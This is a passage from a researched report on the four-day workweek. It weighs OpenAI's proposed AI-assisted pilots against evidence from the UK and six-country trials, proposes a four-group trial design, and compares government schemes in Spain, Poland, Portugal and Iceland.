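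The cut OpenAI proposes is no larger than ones Americans have already been through, but the first of those took about 40 years and the second about 20. A single employer running a pilot might try to make the same cut in six months.

Many of the later reductions came as holidays. In the Netherlands, vacations and public holidays rose from four days a year in 1870 to almost 38 in 2000. A four-day week would equal 46 days of leave a year, and the 34 days the Dutch gained are about three-quarters of that. The Dutch experience is encouraging for the part of OpenAI's clause about bankable time off, which doesn't require closing the office on Fridays.

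Higher productivity made shorter hours possible, but it doesn't explain when hours fell. They fell fastest between 1913 and 1938, a period that included the First World War and the Great Depression. In South Korea, hours rose sharply from 1950 to 1980, while the country was industrialising, and started to fall only in the mid-1980s.

Income also explains little of the difference between countries today. *How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) compiles labour surveys from 160 countries with 97% of the world's population. Some of the shortest hours per adult are in France, South Africa and Afghanistan, which have very different incomes. Gethin and Saez conclude that people in rich countries work less mainly because of limits on working time and the spread of formal employment contracts. People also work less where taxes on labour are high, but *Global Working Hours* (Gethin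 and Saez, 2025) finds that this link disappears after accounting for working-time rules and the size of the formal sector.

These are correlations, so they don't prove that the rules caused the shorter hours. Voters who want more free time may elect governments that limit working hours, and employers may accept a legal limit more readily when most already meet it. Still, the comparison suggests that a country is unlikely to reach a four-day week just by getting richer.

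Gethin and Saez also found that Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, average about 30 hours of paid work a week, almost exactly the same as in 1900. Men work fewer hours than they did, but many more women have paid jobs. A household may therefore not feel that it has gained much free time since 1900, even though the normal working week is far shorter. Two parents who both work 40 hours are not at home during the week, so they might get more from a free Friday than a 1950s couple with one earner would have.

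### The AI companies' own answers

In an interview on the podcast Relentless, published on 25 July as Morse's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman predicted that AI won't bring a short working week. Most of the coverage left out his first point, reported in Hola's *Sam Altman has bad news for anyone hoping AI will lead to* (2026), that technology had moved society towards more leisure and that people have more free time than at many earlier points in history. But he said "the four-hour workweek at mass scale in society" never arrives, and he didn't expect AI to change that.

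Hola's headline nevertheless reported the four hours as a four-day week, as did the headline of TechRadar's *Feeling stressed and overworked?*. Tangermann went further and described Altman as ruling out a shorter week of any kind. Altman may have misspoken or been thinking of *The 4-Hour Workweek*, a 2007 self-help book popular with founders. But as quoted, his remark does not rule out a 32-hour week.

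Altman's forecast therefore doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's April proposal. The proposal is also a recommendation, not a forecast, and someone who doubts that employers will shorten the week unprompted has a good reason to recommend incentives. Altman's reasons are harder to reconcile with the proposal, because they apply to 32 hours about as well as to four hours. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says AI won't shorten the workweek because humans secretly enjoy* (2026) reported him saying that people "always want more" and that life is "like a relative game". He expects everyone to be much busier than they expected, and secretly happy about it. TechSpot objected that this is easier to believe of people with creative careers than of people in monotonous jobs, who might be delighted to work less for the same pay.

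Altman's relative game is much the same as Keynes's relative needs, and it supports shorter hours better than Altman seemed to think. If people work long hours mainly to keep up with one another, they would lose little if everyone cut back at once, because their ranking wouldn't change. But they can't easily cut back alone, like the lawyer in the rat race.

At a staff meeting in July, an employee asked Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, whether the company could use its gains from AI to bring back "Meta Days", a cancelled scheme that had given staff a few extra days off. Bosworth called the question "very dumb" and said he hoped people would use the extra time to do "even more and cooler stuff" for users. This account comes from three people on the call, cited in *Meta's CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off* (Stan, 2026). Bosworth later apologised for responding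 too harshly and acknowledged that the question may have been a joke.

The employee was asking for very little. AI saves even the average American worker about five days a year, so a shortage of saved time was probably not among Bosworth's reasons. Meta had also cut 8,000 jobs in May, while planning to spend up to $135 billion on AI infrastructure this year. It has therefore moved towards two of the three uses of saved time, more output and fewer people, although the cuts don't show that AI was already doing the work of those who left.

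In BBC interviews relayed by TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), employees said major pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic can last for weeks and involve more than 90 hours of work a week. A former OpenAI employee who left last year reported working at least 70 hours most weeks and said the company hadn't tried a four-day week while they were there. These accounts come from a few people, nearly all unnamed, so they can't show what a typical week is like at either company. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to the BBC's requests for comment.

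AI labs racing to release better models aren't typical employers. A lab that falls a few months behind may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, so it can use almost any amount of extra work. An insurer whose clerks finish the week's claims on Thursday loses much less by closing the claims office on Friday. The labs' hours are therefore weak evidence of how AI will affect most people's working hours. They do show that having the best tools isn't enough to shorten the workweek when an employer has a more urgent use for the time. OpenAI could still try its own proposal in departments less involved in developing models, such as payroll or facilities, and publish the results.

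### When one firm can't move alone

Suppose two insurers compete for the same customers, and both have become 25% more productive. If both move to a four-day week at the same pay, their wages per claim stay at $25 and neither loses business to the other. If only one does, the other's wages per claim can fall to $20, which lets it charge lower prices. Each may therefore stay at 40 hours even if both managers and all their staff would prefer 32.

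A law or a collective agreement covering the whole industry solves this problem, because each insurer then knows that its rivals have to shorten the week too. American insurers would have trouble agreeing to this among themselves, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competing employers about pay and working conditions, but bargaining with a union is largely exempt. The pressure from competitors is the best argument for Nemitz's view that binding agreements are better than incentives, because a subsidy can persuade one firm to run a pilot, but the firm still has the same competitors when the subsidy ends.

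A common rule also has drawbacks. The firms in an industry don't all save the same amount of time. An insurer whose productivity has risen 25% can move to a 32-hour week, but one with a 5% gain would have to hire more people or turn away work. The rule may not cover foreign competitors. An agreement could allow for differences in time saved by fixing the share that goes to staff instead of the number of hours. If that share were half, clerks at the first insurer would work 36 hours and those at the second about 39. But someone would have to measure the savings, and managers and staff would both have reasons to dispute the figures.

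A four-day week also means losing the output people would have produced on the fifth day. Jarosch and colleagues modelled legal limits on the German working week, assuming that pay falls in proportion to hours. Workers did best with a limit of 37 hours, and even a limit of 32 left them better off on balance, with the largest benefits going to people on high incomes. But when they also counted lost profits and tax revenue, every limit below 43 hours caused a small net loss unless shorter hours themselves made people more productive. A gain from AI that people would have had at 40 hours anyway doesn't change this calculation much. It makes the country richer and better able to afford the fifth day off, but the country would still lose that day's output.

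A single employer can sometimes shorten its workweek before others do. A city permit office has a fairly fixed number of applications and no competitors, although taxpayers may prefer lower costs to shorter hours for its staff. A private employer could recover the cost gradually by giving smaller raises. If the four-day insurer gives no raises while rivals raise hourly pay by 3% a year, their hourly pay will match its own after about seven and a half years. By then its clerks will still earn $1,000 a week, as OpenAI's clause requires, for 32 hours of work, but they will have given up the extra $250 a week that clerks elsewhere earn for working 40.

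## How four-day week trials work and what they have found

Some employers have shortened the week without waiting for their competitors. In 2018 Andrew Barnes offered everyone at Perpetual Guardian, a finance company in New Zealand, a 32-hour week at full pay for eight weeks, provided they got through as much work as before. According to ZNetwork, the staff loved the schedule and their productivity didn't suffer. Barnes and Charlotte Lockhart later founded 4 Day Week Global, a non-profit that has run trials in several countries. Researchers call this arrangement the "100-80-100" model, and OpenAI's proposal is much the same, with AI added. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* defines the model as 100% of the previous performance in 80% of the hours for 100% of the pay.

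### From signing up to deciding

*The Results Are In* (Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical trial, which ran in the United Kingdom from June to December 2022. 4 Day Week Global organised it with a British campaign group and the research organisation Autonomy. Seventy companies and non-profits volunteered, but nine dropped out before the start. Most of these felt unprepared, while others had trouble measuring performance in some departments. OpenAI's pilots would probably also lose employers that have trouble measuring performance, since the pilots have to show that output stayed constant.

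The other 61 spent two months preparing, with workshops, coaching and advice from companies that had already shortened their week. Much of the preparation is finding work that can stop. One conservation charity limited the number and length of its meetings, reviewed their agendas and changed how staff wrote emails. In an earlier trial, Microsoft's Japanese office capped meetings at 30 minutes and five people, according to Schawbel. Under those limits, a weekly one-hour meeting of ten people would take two and a half hours of staff time instead of ten, saving almost one person's working day each week.

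Companies also have to decide who is off when. A video game studio closed on Fridays because its staff needed to work together. A marketing agency paired people with similar skills, so that one of each pair was always in. A restaurant opened for longer in summer than in winter, and its staff averaged 32 hours a week over the year. A few companies let staff keep the day off only if they met their targets.

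The trial lasted six months. Employees answered surveys before, during and at the end of it, and their answers went to researchers, not to their employer. Companies reported their revenue, absences, resignations and new hires every month and could add two measures of their own. The companies kept such different records that they had no common measure of productivity, which is understandable because a care provider and an advertising agency produce nothing comparable. As a result, nobody could check whether the group as a whole had maintained its output. At the end, each company decided whether to continue.

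### The six-country study

*Work time reduction via a four-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2025) is the largest study of these trials. It covers 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand.

The journal had rejected an earlier version in March 2024. All four reviewers raised concerns about the design, and three objected that it had no comparison group, so any improvement might have happened anyway. Fan and colleagues then surveyed staff at 12 American companies that had attended an information session about the trials but hadn't joined a trial. These employees, about 300 according to Allwork.Space, didn't know the surveys were related to a four-day week.

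Employees in the trials cut their working week by about five hours on average, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*. Their burnout fell, and their job satisfaction, mental health and physical health improved, though physical health improved the least. Hours and well-being hardly changed at the 12 comparison companies. Better sleep, less fatigue and feeling more able to do the job well seemed to explain much of the improvement. The benefits largely remained 12 months after the trials began, although job satisfaction had lost some of its initial gain.

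People who cut their hours most improved most. But people whose hours didn't fall at all also improved, as a table that Fan and colleagues prepared for the reviewers shows. Each figure is the change relative to the comparison companies:

| Change in weekly hours | Burnout (1 to 5) | Job satisfaction (0 to 10) | Mental health (1 to 5) | Physical health (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 or more fewer | −0.72 | +1.39 | +0.63 | +0.35 |
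| 5 to 7 fewer | −0.65 | +1.28 | +0.48 | +0.26 |
| 1 to 4 fewer | −0.55 | +1.09 | +0.43 | +0.26 |
| Same or more | −0.45 | +0.85 | +0.32 | +0.18 |

Employees whose hours stayed the same or rose improved about three-fifths as much on burnout and job satisfaction as those whose hours fell by eight or more. They may have benefited from fewer pointless meetings, or from having Friday off even if they worked longer on the other four days. But they may also have given more positive answers in the hope of keeping the scheme, or the trial companies may have been becoming better places to work for other reasons. The last two explanations would inflate the results for everyone. If they account for all of the improvement among employees whose hours didn't fall, a cut of eight hours or more reduces burnout by about 0.28 points instead of 0.72.

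Fan and colleagues doubt that people exaggerated much. Employees' satisfaction with their time rose by two points out of ten, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 points for their finances, relationships and life as a whole, so they weren't just rating everything highly. This is only partly reassuring, because people hoping to keep a day off would have most reason to exaggerate their satisfaction with their time.

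The companies also chose to take part, and Fan and colleagues accept that this probably makes the average effect look larger than it is. The comparison companies only partly solve this problem. They were interested enough to attend a session but did not join, and whatever stopped them, perhaps a bad year or a doubtful manager, could also have affected their staff's well-being. They were all American, and Fan and colleagues surveyed them later than most of the trial companies.

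Most of the organisations were non-profits or in professional services, and most of the employees had degrees. Fan and colleagues found similar benefits across occupations, but a sample like this contains few factory or shop workers. One reviewer doubted that "working smarter" could do much for productivity in jobs such as health care. Fan and colleagues replied that hospitals and restaurants benefit in another way, through fewer resignations. That would save a hospital money on recruitment, but it would still need someone to cover a nurse's fifth shift.

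Well-being is also only half of what OpenAI wants to test. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* notes that the study didn't analyse company-wide productivity. At Work Partnership's *Four-day week revisited* (2026) remarks of such research in general that it is hardly surprising people like working less for the same pay.

### The UK pilot and its follow-up

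The British pilot provides better documentation of the companies, but its well-being findings probably aren't independent of the six-country study. The same Boston College team ran the staff surveys and likely included the British companies in that study. Around 2,900 people took part in the pilot, and two-thirds of the companies that gave details had 25 employees or fewer.

When the pilot ended, 56 of the 61 companies carried on with the shorter week. Pignon, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Making It Stick*, found that at least 54 still had it a year later and that 31 had made it permanent. Five had stopped, and two didn't reply. Just under 500 employees at 47 companies answered the survey all three times:

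| | Before | End of pilot | One year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly hours | 38.1 | 33.8 | 33.1 |
| Work intensity (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.53 | 3.39 |
| Burnout (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Job satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.19 | 7.88 | 7.62 |

These 500 people are about a sixth of the participants, and anyone who had since left their company is probably missing. Still, the figures give little sign that the benefits wear off within 18 months.

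Hours fell by much less than the name "four-day week" suggests. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of the research, lists the pilot as a cut from 40 hours to 32, but employees reported that their hours fell from 38 to 34 during the pilot, and to 33 a year later. Some companies had offered less than a full day off, and some employees still did a little work on the fifth day. To keep output constant, employees had to raise productivity by about 12% during the pilot and 15% a year later, while OpenAI's version would require 25%. The trials therefore offer fairly good evidence for a week of 33 or 34 hours, but weaker evidence that people can do 40 hours' work in 32.

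Even so, it isn't certain that output stayed constant. Managers rated the pilot's effect on productivity at 7.5 out of 10 on average, which is a favourable opinion rather than a measurement. Revenue rose by 1.4% over the six months at the 23 companies that supplied enough data. At another 24, it was 35% higher than in a comparable period before the pilot, usually the same months of 2021.

Revenue is a poor measure of output. Consumer prices in Britain were roughly 10% higher than a year earlier for much of the pilot, so a company could earn more while producing less. A company can also be paid this year for work it did last year. The 35% figure seems far too large for a shorter week to have caused. More likely, the companies were growing quickly or recovering from the pandemic, and a growing company can more easily afford to experiment.

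I would be more persuasive to look at what managers did than at how they scored the pilot.

Employers could see whether deadlines slipped or customers complained, and nearly all of them kept the shorter week. But a manager might reasonably accept slightly less output to keep staff, which would not meet OpenAI's condition that output stay constant. Resignations fell from 2 to 0.8 per 100 employees, although the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

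Returning to five days would also have been unpopular, since 96% of employees preferred four. Lewis and colleagues asked these employees how large a raise they would want from their next job to work five days again. About 46% would accept 25% or less, while just over half wanted more or wouldn't go back for any amount. A 25% raise gives someone on a true 32-hour week the same hourly pay for 40 hours. Many employees therefore valued the day off at more than their hourly wage.

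*Latest four-day working week trial delivers 100% success rate* (Pickard-Whitehead, 2025) reports that all 17 organisations in a later British pilot kept shorter hours. But five of them chose a nine-day fortnight, which gives staff half as much extra time off as a four-day week.

### Faster work and employers that went back

A team can also finish its work early by hurrying. In the UK pilot, 62% of employees said their pace of work had increased and only 2% said it had slowed down, while 20% said their workload had grown. Yet employees' average rating of their work intensity barely changed from before the pilot to after it. The wording of the questions may explain the difference, because people who have just lost a working day may think of the times they rushed when asked whether their pace has changed. A year later, intensity was slightly lower than before the pilot. Perhaps people hurried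 at first and then found more tasks they could drop.

At some companies, staff kept hurrying. Tech.co's *4-Day Work Week Is “More Stressful” Claims Company After Trial* describes a trial at Krystal, a British web-hosting company. Its chief executive, Simon Blackler, concluded that the extra rest had not raised output by the 20% needed to replace the lost day, and that the other four days had become more stressful. Fitting five days' work into four actually requires 25% more output per day. Krystal went back to five days but let staff finish at five o'clock instead of six, which saves them five hours a week, as much as the average employee gained in the six-country study.

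Safeguard Global, an international payroll and hiring company, dropped its compulsory four-day week after some employees worked longer from Monday to Thursday and burned out, and others secretly worked on Fridays (Fortune, *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win*, 2026). Its chief executive concluded that a four-day week doesn't suit everyone (Reynolds, *I tried a 4-day workweek at my company and it failed*, 2026). The company may also have removed too little work. An employee with 40 hours of tasks and Fridays off has to work ten-hour days or work on Friday anyway.

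The supermarket chain Asda tried fitting 44 hours into four 11-hour shifts but scrapped the schedule after exhausted staff complained, Fortune (2024) reported. Because Asda didn't cut anyone's hours, its experience is not evidence against a 32-hour week. But the experience of Safeguard Global's staff shows that an official cut in hours can turn into something similar in practice.

Customers' needs can stop a company from keeping a four-day week even when its staff benefit. Thrive, a British company with 115 employees, saw health benefits in a trial with the University of Sussex but decided not to make the four-day week permanent because its clients needed service on all five days (Fortune (2024)). A small consultancy in the UK pilot gave up partly for the same reason. It also struggled to treat its few employees equally, and its managers seem to have lost interest. A company can stagger days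 off to stay open all week, but only if colleagues can do one another's work.

Brick Media, an American company that gives its employees Fridays off, avoids overloading them by capping workloads and hiring more staff. Lin (2026), in *A CEO gave his employees Fridays off*, reports that its revenue has grown by about 160% in three years while profit margins have stayed flat, and that resignations fell from six in 2022 to none so far in 2026. This suggests that a growing company can afford to give staff Fridays off, but because Brick Media added people, it doesn't show whether the same people can do five days' work in four.

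### What AI contributes

Generative AI can have contributed very little to most of these results. Perpetual Guardian ran its trial in 2018. Microsoft's Japanese office reported a 40% rise in productivity in 2019, more than enough to make up for the lost day. The UK pilot ended in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out. The six-country study already covered 123 organisations in the version that the journal rejected in March 2024, so most of the trials took place before AI was common at work. The companies mainly cut meetings and other low-value tasks, and some staff worked faster.

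This partly supports OpenAI's case. If reorganising work can save five of the eight hours a week, AI would need to save only the other three, which is what the median AI user in the euro area already reports. The two savings may overlap, though. If AI saves someone an hour a week by summarising meetings, and the company then cancels those meetings, the hour counts only once. The companies in the trials also volunteered, so an ordinary employer might find fewer than five hours to cut.

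Some people now credit AI with shorter weeks. The Taiwanese news article *AI提升生產力改寫工作時間 四天工作制成全球新趨勢* (何, 2026) describes companies in California and New York that let staff start their weekend on Thursday afternoon if they have finished their work, and business leaders who say AI agents cut 40 hours of routine work to under 24. It doesn't name the companies or explain how they measured the saving. It also cites British research in which a 32-hour week combined with AI tools reduced burnout by up to 71%. That figure appears to come from the 2022 UK pilot, in which 71% of employees reported less burnout. If so, it measures how many people improved, not how much they improved, and the pilot wasn't designed to include AI tools.

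Advocates of shorter hours also link them to AI. In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, the journalist Jared Lindzon argues that a four-day week can help companies compete in an AI-driven economy. His co-author, Joe O'Connor, runs a company called Work Time Revolution, so he has an interest in persuading employers.

Even a careful survey showing that companies with a four-day week use more AI would be weak evidence that AI makes a shorter week possible. Small software companies may be keen on both, managers who like experiments may try both in the same year, and profitable companies can afford both. The shorter week could also lead to more AI use, if staff turn to AI to catch up after losing a working day. A company that brings in AI, cancels half its meetings and closes on Fridays can't tell from its own results whether AI or the cancelled meetings made the Friday closure possible.

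### A trial with four groups

To separate these effects, researchers could compare four randomly assigned groups of teams: one with AI and a 32-hour week, one with AI and a 40-hour week, and two without AI on the same schedules. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning individuals, because someone with Fridays off may leave work for a colleague who has to come in.

Suppose insurance clerks each settle 40 claims in a 40-hour week before the trial. After six months, the invented results are:

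| Claims per clerk per week | 40 hours | 32 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 42 | 36 |
| With AI | 46 | 40 |

The clerks with AI settled as many claims in a 32-hour week as they had in 40 hours, so a pilot consisting only of them would seem to prove that AI had made up for the lost day. At their old pace, they would have settled 32 claims, eight fewer than before. The clerks without AI settled 36 in the same hours, so better organisation or faster work accounts for four of those eight claims and AI for the other four. If the clerks without AI had also reached 40, the company could have had its four-day week without buying the software. The table also shows that each clerk with AI would have settled six more claims in a 40-hour week, which is the output the employer gives up for the shorter week.

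All four groups should go through the same two months of preparation. Otherwise only the teams with a shorter week would cut their meetings, and the 40-hour teams would look less productive than they could be.

Claims alone aren't enough to judge the result. Researchers would also need to record:

- **Quality and service:** errors, waiting times and complaints, because a clerk can settle claims faster by checking less.
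- **Task counts:** any work that isn't on a list drawn up before the trial.
- **Out-of-hours work:** evenings and days off, from both computer logs and diaries, since Safeguard Global's staff hid their Fridays.
- **Staffing:** new hires, temporary workers and any work passed to other teams.

Recording this much can discourage employees from working a shorter week. At one British company that monitored productivity as a condition of the shorter week, some employees kept their old hours to avoid the scrutiny. Reporting results only for whole teams might help.

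The trial would have to be large to detect the difference between 36 claims and 40, which is about 10%. If output typically varies by 15% between teams for unrelated reasons, each of the four groups would need about 35 teams, or 140 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing whether AI saves more time when people have a day off to look forward to, the most interesting possibility for OpenAI, would take at least twice as many teams. In the Berkeley study, people who weren't promised a day off filled their time with new tasks.

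Keeping AI away from half the teams may be harder still, because many employees already use it, sometimes without telling their employer. A company could instead give some teams a new AI agent six months before the others. Comparing the two groups would measure what the agent adds to the tools people already have, which is closer to what most employers now have to decide.

A trial of a year or more would give managers time to raise their targets, but few companies would agree to have their working hours assigned at random for that long. Fan suggested to Dolan that very large companies could randomise between their own teams, or that governments could sponsor trials and offer tax credits to businesses that take part.

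## How governments have paid for or required shorter weeks

OpenAI asked for incentives without naming any, but governments have several examples to draw on. Spain and Poland have offered employers grants, Portugal has run a trial without them, and Iceland and an English council have shortened their own employees' hours. American legislators have proposed tax credits and a lower overtime threshold.

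Poland's scheme comes closest to what OpenAI described, because employers can spend the grant on AI tools and have to reach a 20% cut in hours. The Polish labour ministry announced the scheme in June 2025, more than nine months before OpenAI published its paper, so it isn't a response to OpenAI.

### Grants in Spain and Poland

In December 2022 the Spanish government announced €10 million for small and medium-sized industrial firms that cut hours without cutting pay. The minimum cut was half a day a week, or 10% of a 40-hour week, according to Euronews' *Spain to trial a cut in work hours* (2022), though The Corner, a Spanish business site, described the scheme as a test of the four-day week. Firms had to keep the shorter hours for two years and could offer them only to permanent full-time employees. According to the law firm Garrigues, applicants also needed at least three years of industrial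 activity and couldn't belong to the public sector.

The Ministerio de Industria, Comercio y Turismo (2023), Spain's industry ministry, opened applications the following April with a budget of €9.6 million. A grant could cover up to 90% of the cost of a firm's plan, to a maximum of €200,000. The budget was enough to give 48 firms the maximum, but only 42 applied. In September 2024 the ministry announced the final awards in *La EOI resuelve la convocatoria de ayudas para proyectos piloto* (2024). Five firms would share almost €530,000, about 5.5% of the budget.

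Poland had a similar amount to spend and far more interest:

| | Spain | Poland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | €9.6 million | 50 million zloty (€12 million) |
| Who could apply | Industrial firms, small and medium-sized | Any employer at least a year old |
| Minimum cut in hours | 10% for two years | 10% for six months, then 20% for six months |
| Maximum grant | €200,000 | 1 million zloty (€235,000) |
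| Applications | 42 | 1,994 |
| Employers funded | 5 | 82 signed, 78 still taking part in November 2026 |
| Money awarded | €0.53 million | 43.4 million zloty (about €10.2 million) |

The maximum grants were nearly the same, so their size doesn't explain why Poland got almost 50 times as many applications as Spain. Spain excluded shops, offices and public bodies, which are often the easiest places to shorten the week. It also asked for a long commitment. The Ministerio de Industria, Comercio y Turismo wanted firms to raise productivity enough to offset the extra wage costs, and Euronews reported that they had a year to do so. Manufacturers that were confident of doing this hardly needed a grant, while the others would have risked paying for the missing hours for much of the second year.

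The wait can't have helped either, because firms that applied in spring 2023 heard the final decision about 16 months later, and by then an enthusiastic manager may have lost interest or left. The two years ran from the date of the award, so the five projects could not finish before September 2026.

Applying to the Polish ministry was easy, but employers had to meet several conditions to qualify. The labour minister, Dziemianowicz-Bąk (2026), set them out in a written answer to parliament. At least three-quarters of an employer's staff had to have regular employment contracts, and at least half of the staff had to be in the pilot. The employer couldn't cut their pay or worsen their working conditions, and had to keep at least 90% of the jobs it started with. Only 400 of the 1,994 applications passed the formal checks. Flaszyńska (2026), in *Realizacja projektów pilotażowych w ramach naboru*,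 lists common mistakes, such as cutting hours by too little, not describing the new schedule and asking for more than 20,000 zloty per employee.

Polish employers have to keep jobs and pay steady while hours fall, but none of the grant conditions concerns output, so an employer whose staff get less done can still meet them. OpenAI's pilots, by contrast, would have to keep output and service steady.

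### What the Polish grants buy

Employers can spend the money on automation and other tools, part of the wages of the staff involved, and research on how to shorten their week. According to Flaszyńska, they have introduced tools such as chatbots, voice bots, software robots that handle routine office steps, and laptops with dictation software. Some also paid for time management courses and training to prevent burnout.

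The average grant is 542,646 zloty, or about 8,000 zloty per participating employee. Suppose an employee earns 8,000 zloty a month. Cutting their hours by 10% for half the year and 20% for the other half removes hours worth 14,400 zloty, so the average grant would cover slightly more than half of that if none of it were spent on software. A grant near the limit of 20,000 zloty per employee would cover all of those hours and leave money for software.

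From January 2027 the same employer will have no grant, and a 20% cut in hours will remove working time worth 19,200 zloty a year at this salary. XYZ's *Can Poland work less without losing productivity?* suggests the end of state funding may be the biggest test of the scheme. The end of funding will also show more clearly whether the automation worked, because a software robot bought with the grant should still be saving time in 2027, while a wage subsidy will have no lasting benefit.

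Combining wage subsidies, AI tools and shorter hours in one grant makes it hard to tell what each contributed. The ministry could learn a lot by comparing employers that bought AI with those that spent the money on something else, although the two groups may differ in other ways because employers chose how to spend it.

The scheme has also required quite a lot of administrative work for only 80 employers. By April the ministry had answered 1,515 questions from participants, agreed 38 changes to contracts and sent five demands for the return of money that employers had spent on things the grant didn't cover. A national programme for thousands of firms would need much simpler rules.

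### Who takes part in Poland

A grant is wasted on an employer that would have shortened its week anyway. The Polish ministry asked employers in its pilot about this before the hours changed. Łata (2026), in *Wyniki wstępnego badania pracodawców i pracowników realizujących projekty pilotażowe skrócenia czasu pracy*, reports that 76% had neither introduced shorter hours in the previous five years nor planned to, 14% had planned to, and 10% had tried them temporarily in some or all departments.

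If all of the remaining 24% would have gone ahead without a grant, about 10 million of the 43.4 million zloty paid for shorter weeks that would have happened anyway. That figure is probably too high, because employers often don't carry out their plans, but employers that have just accepted public money also have some reason to say they needed it. Most of the grants still seem to have gone to employers that wouldn't otherwise have tried a shorter week, which is better than one might expect from a voluntary scheme.

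The ministry was less successful at reaching people outside offices:

| Occupation | Share of pilot participants | Share of Polish workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office clerks | 38.2% | 7.9% |
| Professionals | 24.1% | 24.7% |
| Industrial and craft workers | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| Machine operators and assemblers | 2.6% | 9.3% |
| Service and sales workers | 2.4% | 12.3% |

Clerks are almost five times as common in the pilot as in the workforce, and service and sales workers are about a fifth as common. The ministry had tried to avoid this by dividing eligible applications into 12 groups by industry and size and reserving places in each. That ensured some variety among employers, but a factory can put its accounts department in the pilot and leave out the production line, as long as half the staff take part.

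Most of the 90 employers the ministry selected were also public bodies. Dziemianowicz-Bąk counted 56, along with 20 service firms and 14 industrial ones. Flaszyńska says the 80 that went ahead were split evenly between public and private. Both counts can't be right under the same definition of a public body, because at least 46 of the 80 would be public even if all ten employers that dropped out were. Perhaps Flaszyńska counted companies owned by towns as private.

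A public body has no competitors and usually no sales, so it can keep a shorter week that would ruin a private firm, and its revenue doesn't show whether it is getting as much done. In an interview with Radio Kraków, a critic named Żurawski complained about the number of public bodies and expected citizens to have to adapt to the offices' new hours. Some employers have dealt with this by giving groups of staff different days off, so that somebody is always in.

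Among the participants, 45.2% would prefer to take their reduction as fewer working days, 31.7% as fewer hours a day and 15.1% as extra leave. Polish employers can offer any of these or a mixture. OpenAI's clause is narrower because it allows leave only after a four-day week pilot.

### Early results

The first reports from Poland are favourable, but they cover little time at the 20% cut in hours. Employers had to cut hours by only 10% until the end of June, so their reports from the first half of the year describe a week of roughly 36 hours. *Second meeting of the Working Group on Reduced Working Hours* (2026) reports that when the ministry's group met on 23 July, about three weeks into the 20% cut, employers described better motivation and engagement but also difficulty reorganising the work.

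Several employers had also left, some before the pilot began (Money.pl's *Rezygnują z krótszego czasu pracy. Problem firm w wielkim teście* (2026)). The number taking part fell from 80 to 78 by October, a small loss given that hours had just dropped for a second time. But employers that left early would presumably lose grant money, so staying in is weaker evidence of success than in a trial without grants.

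In November, Dziemianowicz-Bąk said that 80% of participating employers, or about 62 of the 78, would like to keep the shorter hours at the same pay (Money.pl, *Skrócenie czasu pracy. Ministra pracy*, 2026). In the British pilot, which had no grants, at least 54 of 61 companies still had a shorter week a year after it ended. The figures aren't really comparable, because the first reflects what employers said they wanted while still receiving grants and the second reflects what companies did. The minister also has a political stake in the result. The ministry expects to finish its summary by the end of March 2027 (Money.pl, *4-dniowy tydzień pracy, ta sama pensja. Minister mówi o pierwszych wnioskach*, 2026).

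The data behind that summary should be better than in most trials. The ministry surveyed employers and staff before the hours changed and has repeated the survey every quarter. All the employers and 96% of the staff answered the first round. The trial covers 5,688 employees, about twice as many as the six-country study. It records revenue, profit, staff turnover and sick leave, but it relies on opinion for stress, workload and motivation, and employers rate the well-being of their staff. Łata's description of it as a study of how organisations really function, and not of opinions, is therefore only partly true.

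The plan Łata describes has no comparison group, although the ministry had an unusually good one available in the 310 other employers that passed the formal checks but didn't get a grant. They wanted to shorten their hours as much as the winners did, and those that just missed the cut in each of the 12 groups were probably very similar to those that just made it. Surveying them would have cost little and been especially useful for studying workload, which participants already felt was rising in 2025, before the pilot started. If workload rises again in 2026, the ministry will struggle to tell whether the shorter week caused the increase.

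### Trials without grants

Portugal's 2023 trial shows that governments can attract employers without paying them. The government provided training, advice and an evaluation led by the economist Pedro Gomes and the management researcher Rita Fontinha, but no money. Companies volunteered and could reverse the change. They couldn't cut pay and had to reduce weekly hours, though not necessarily to 32. Forty-one companies with about 1,000 employees took part, 21 of them in a coordinated six-month trial from June. Average hours fell from about 39 a week to 34, much as in the British pilot, and most companies kept some form of shorter week afterwards.

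Portugal recruited 41 companies for its pilot without grants, while Spain recruited five with €9.6 million on offer. The Portuguese companies volunteered at their own expense, so they were probably those that would find a shorter week easiest. A government that wants to learn whether a shorter week works in a factory or a care home may still have to pay. But for software firms and consultancies, advice and an evaluation seem to be enough, and they avoid giving public money to firms that would have shortened their week anyway.

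Governments can also start with their own employees. Reykjavík's city council and the Icelandic government ran trials between 2015 and 2019 that eventually covered about 2,500 people, more than 1% of the country's workforce. Most went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36 at the same pay. Few participants had a full day off, although many newspapers abroad called this a four-day week. *Going Public* (2021), by the Icelandic association Alda and the British research organisation Autonomy, found that services stayed the same or improved in most workplaces and that staff felt less stressed.

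The trials helped unions win shorter hours, or the right to negotiate them, in agreements covering about 86% of Icelandic workers. Do Rzeczy's *Krótszy tydzień pracy w Polsce?* (2026) also credits the trials with spreading shorter hours. However, some private-sector agreements guaranteed a reduction of well under an hour a week. The state had to hire more staff to cover the missing hours in hospitals and other shift-based workplaces, which cost several billion krónur a year.

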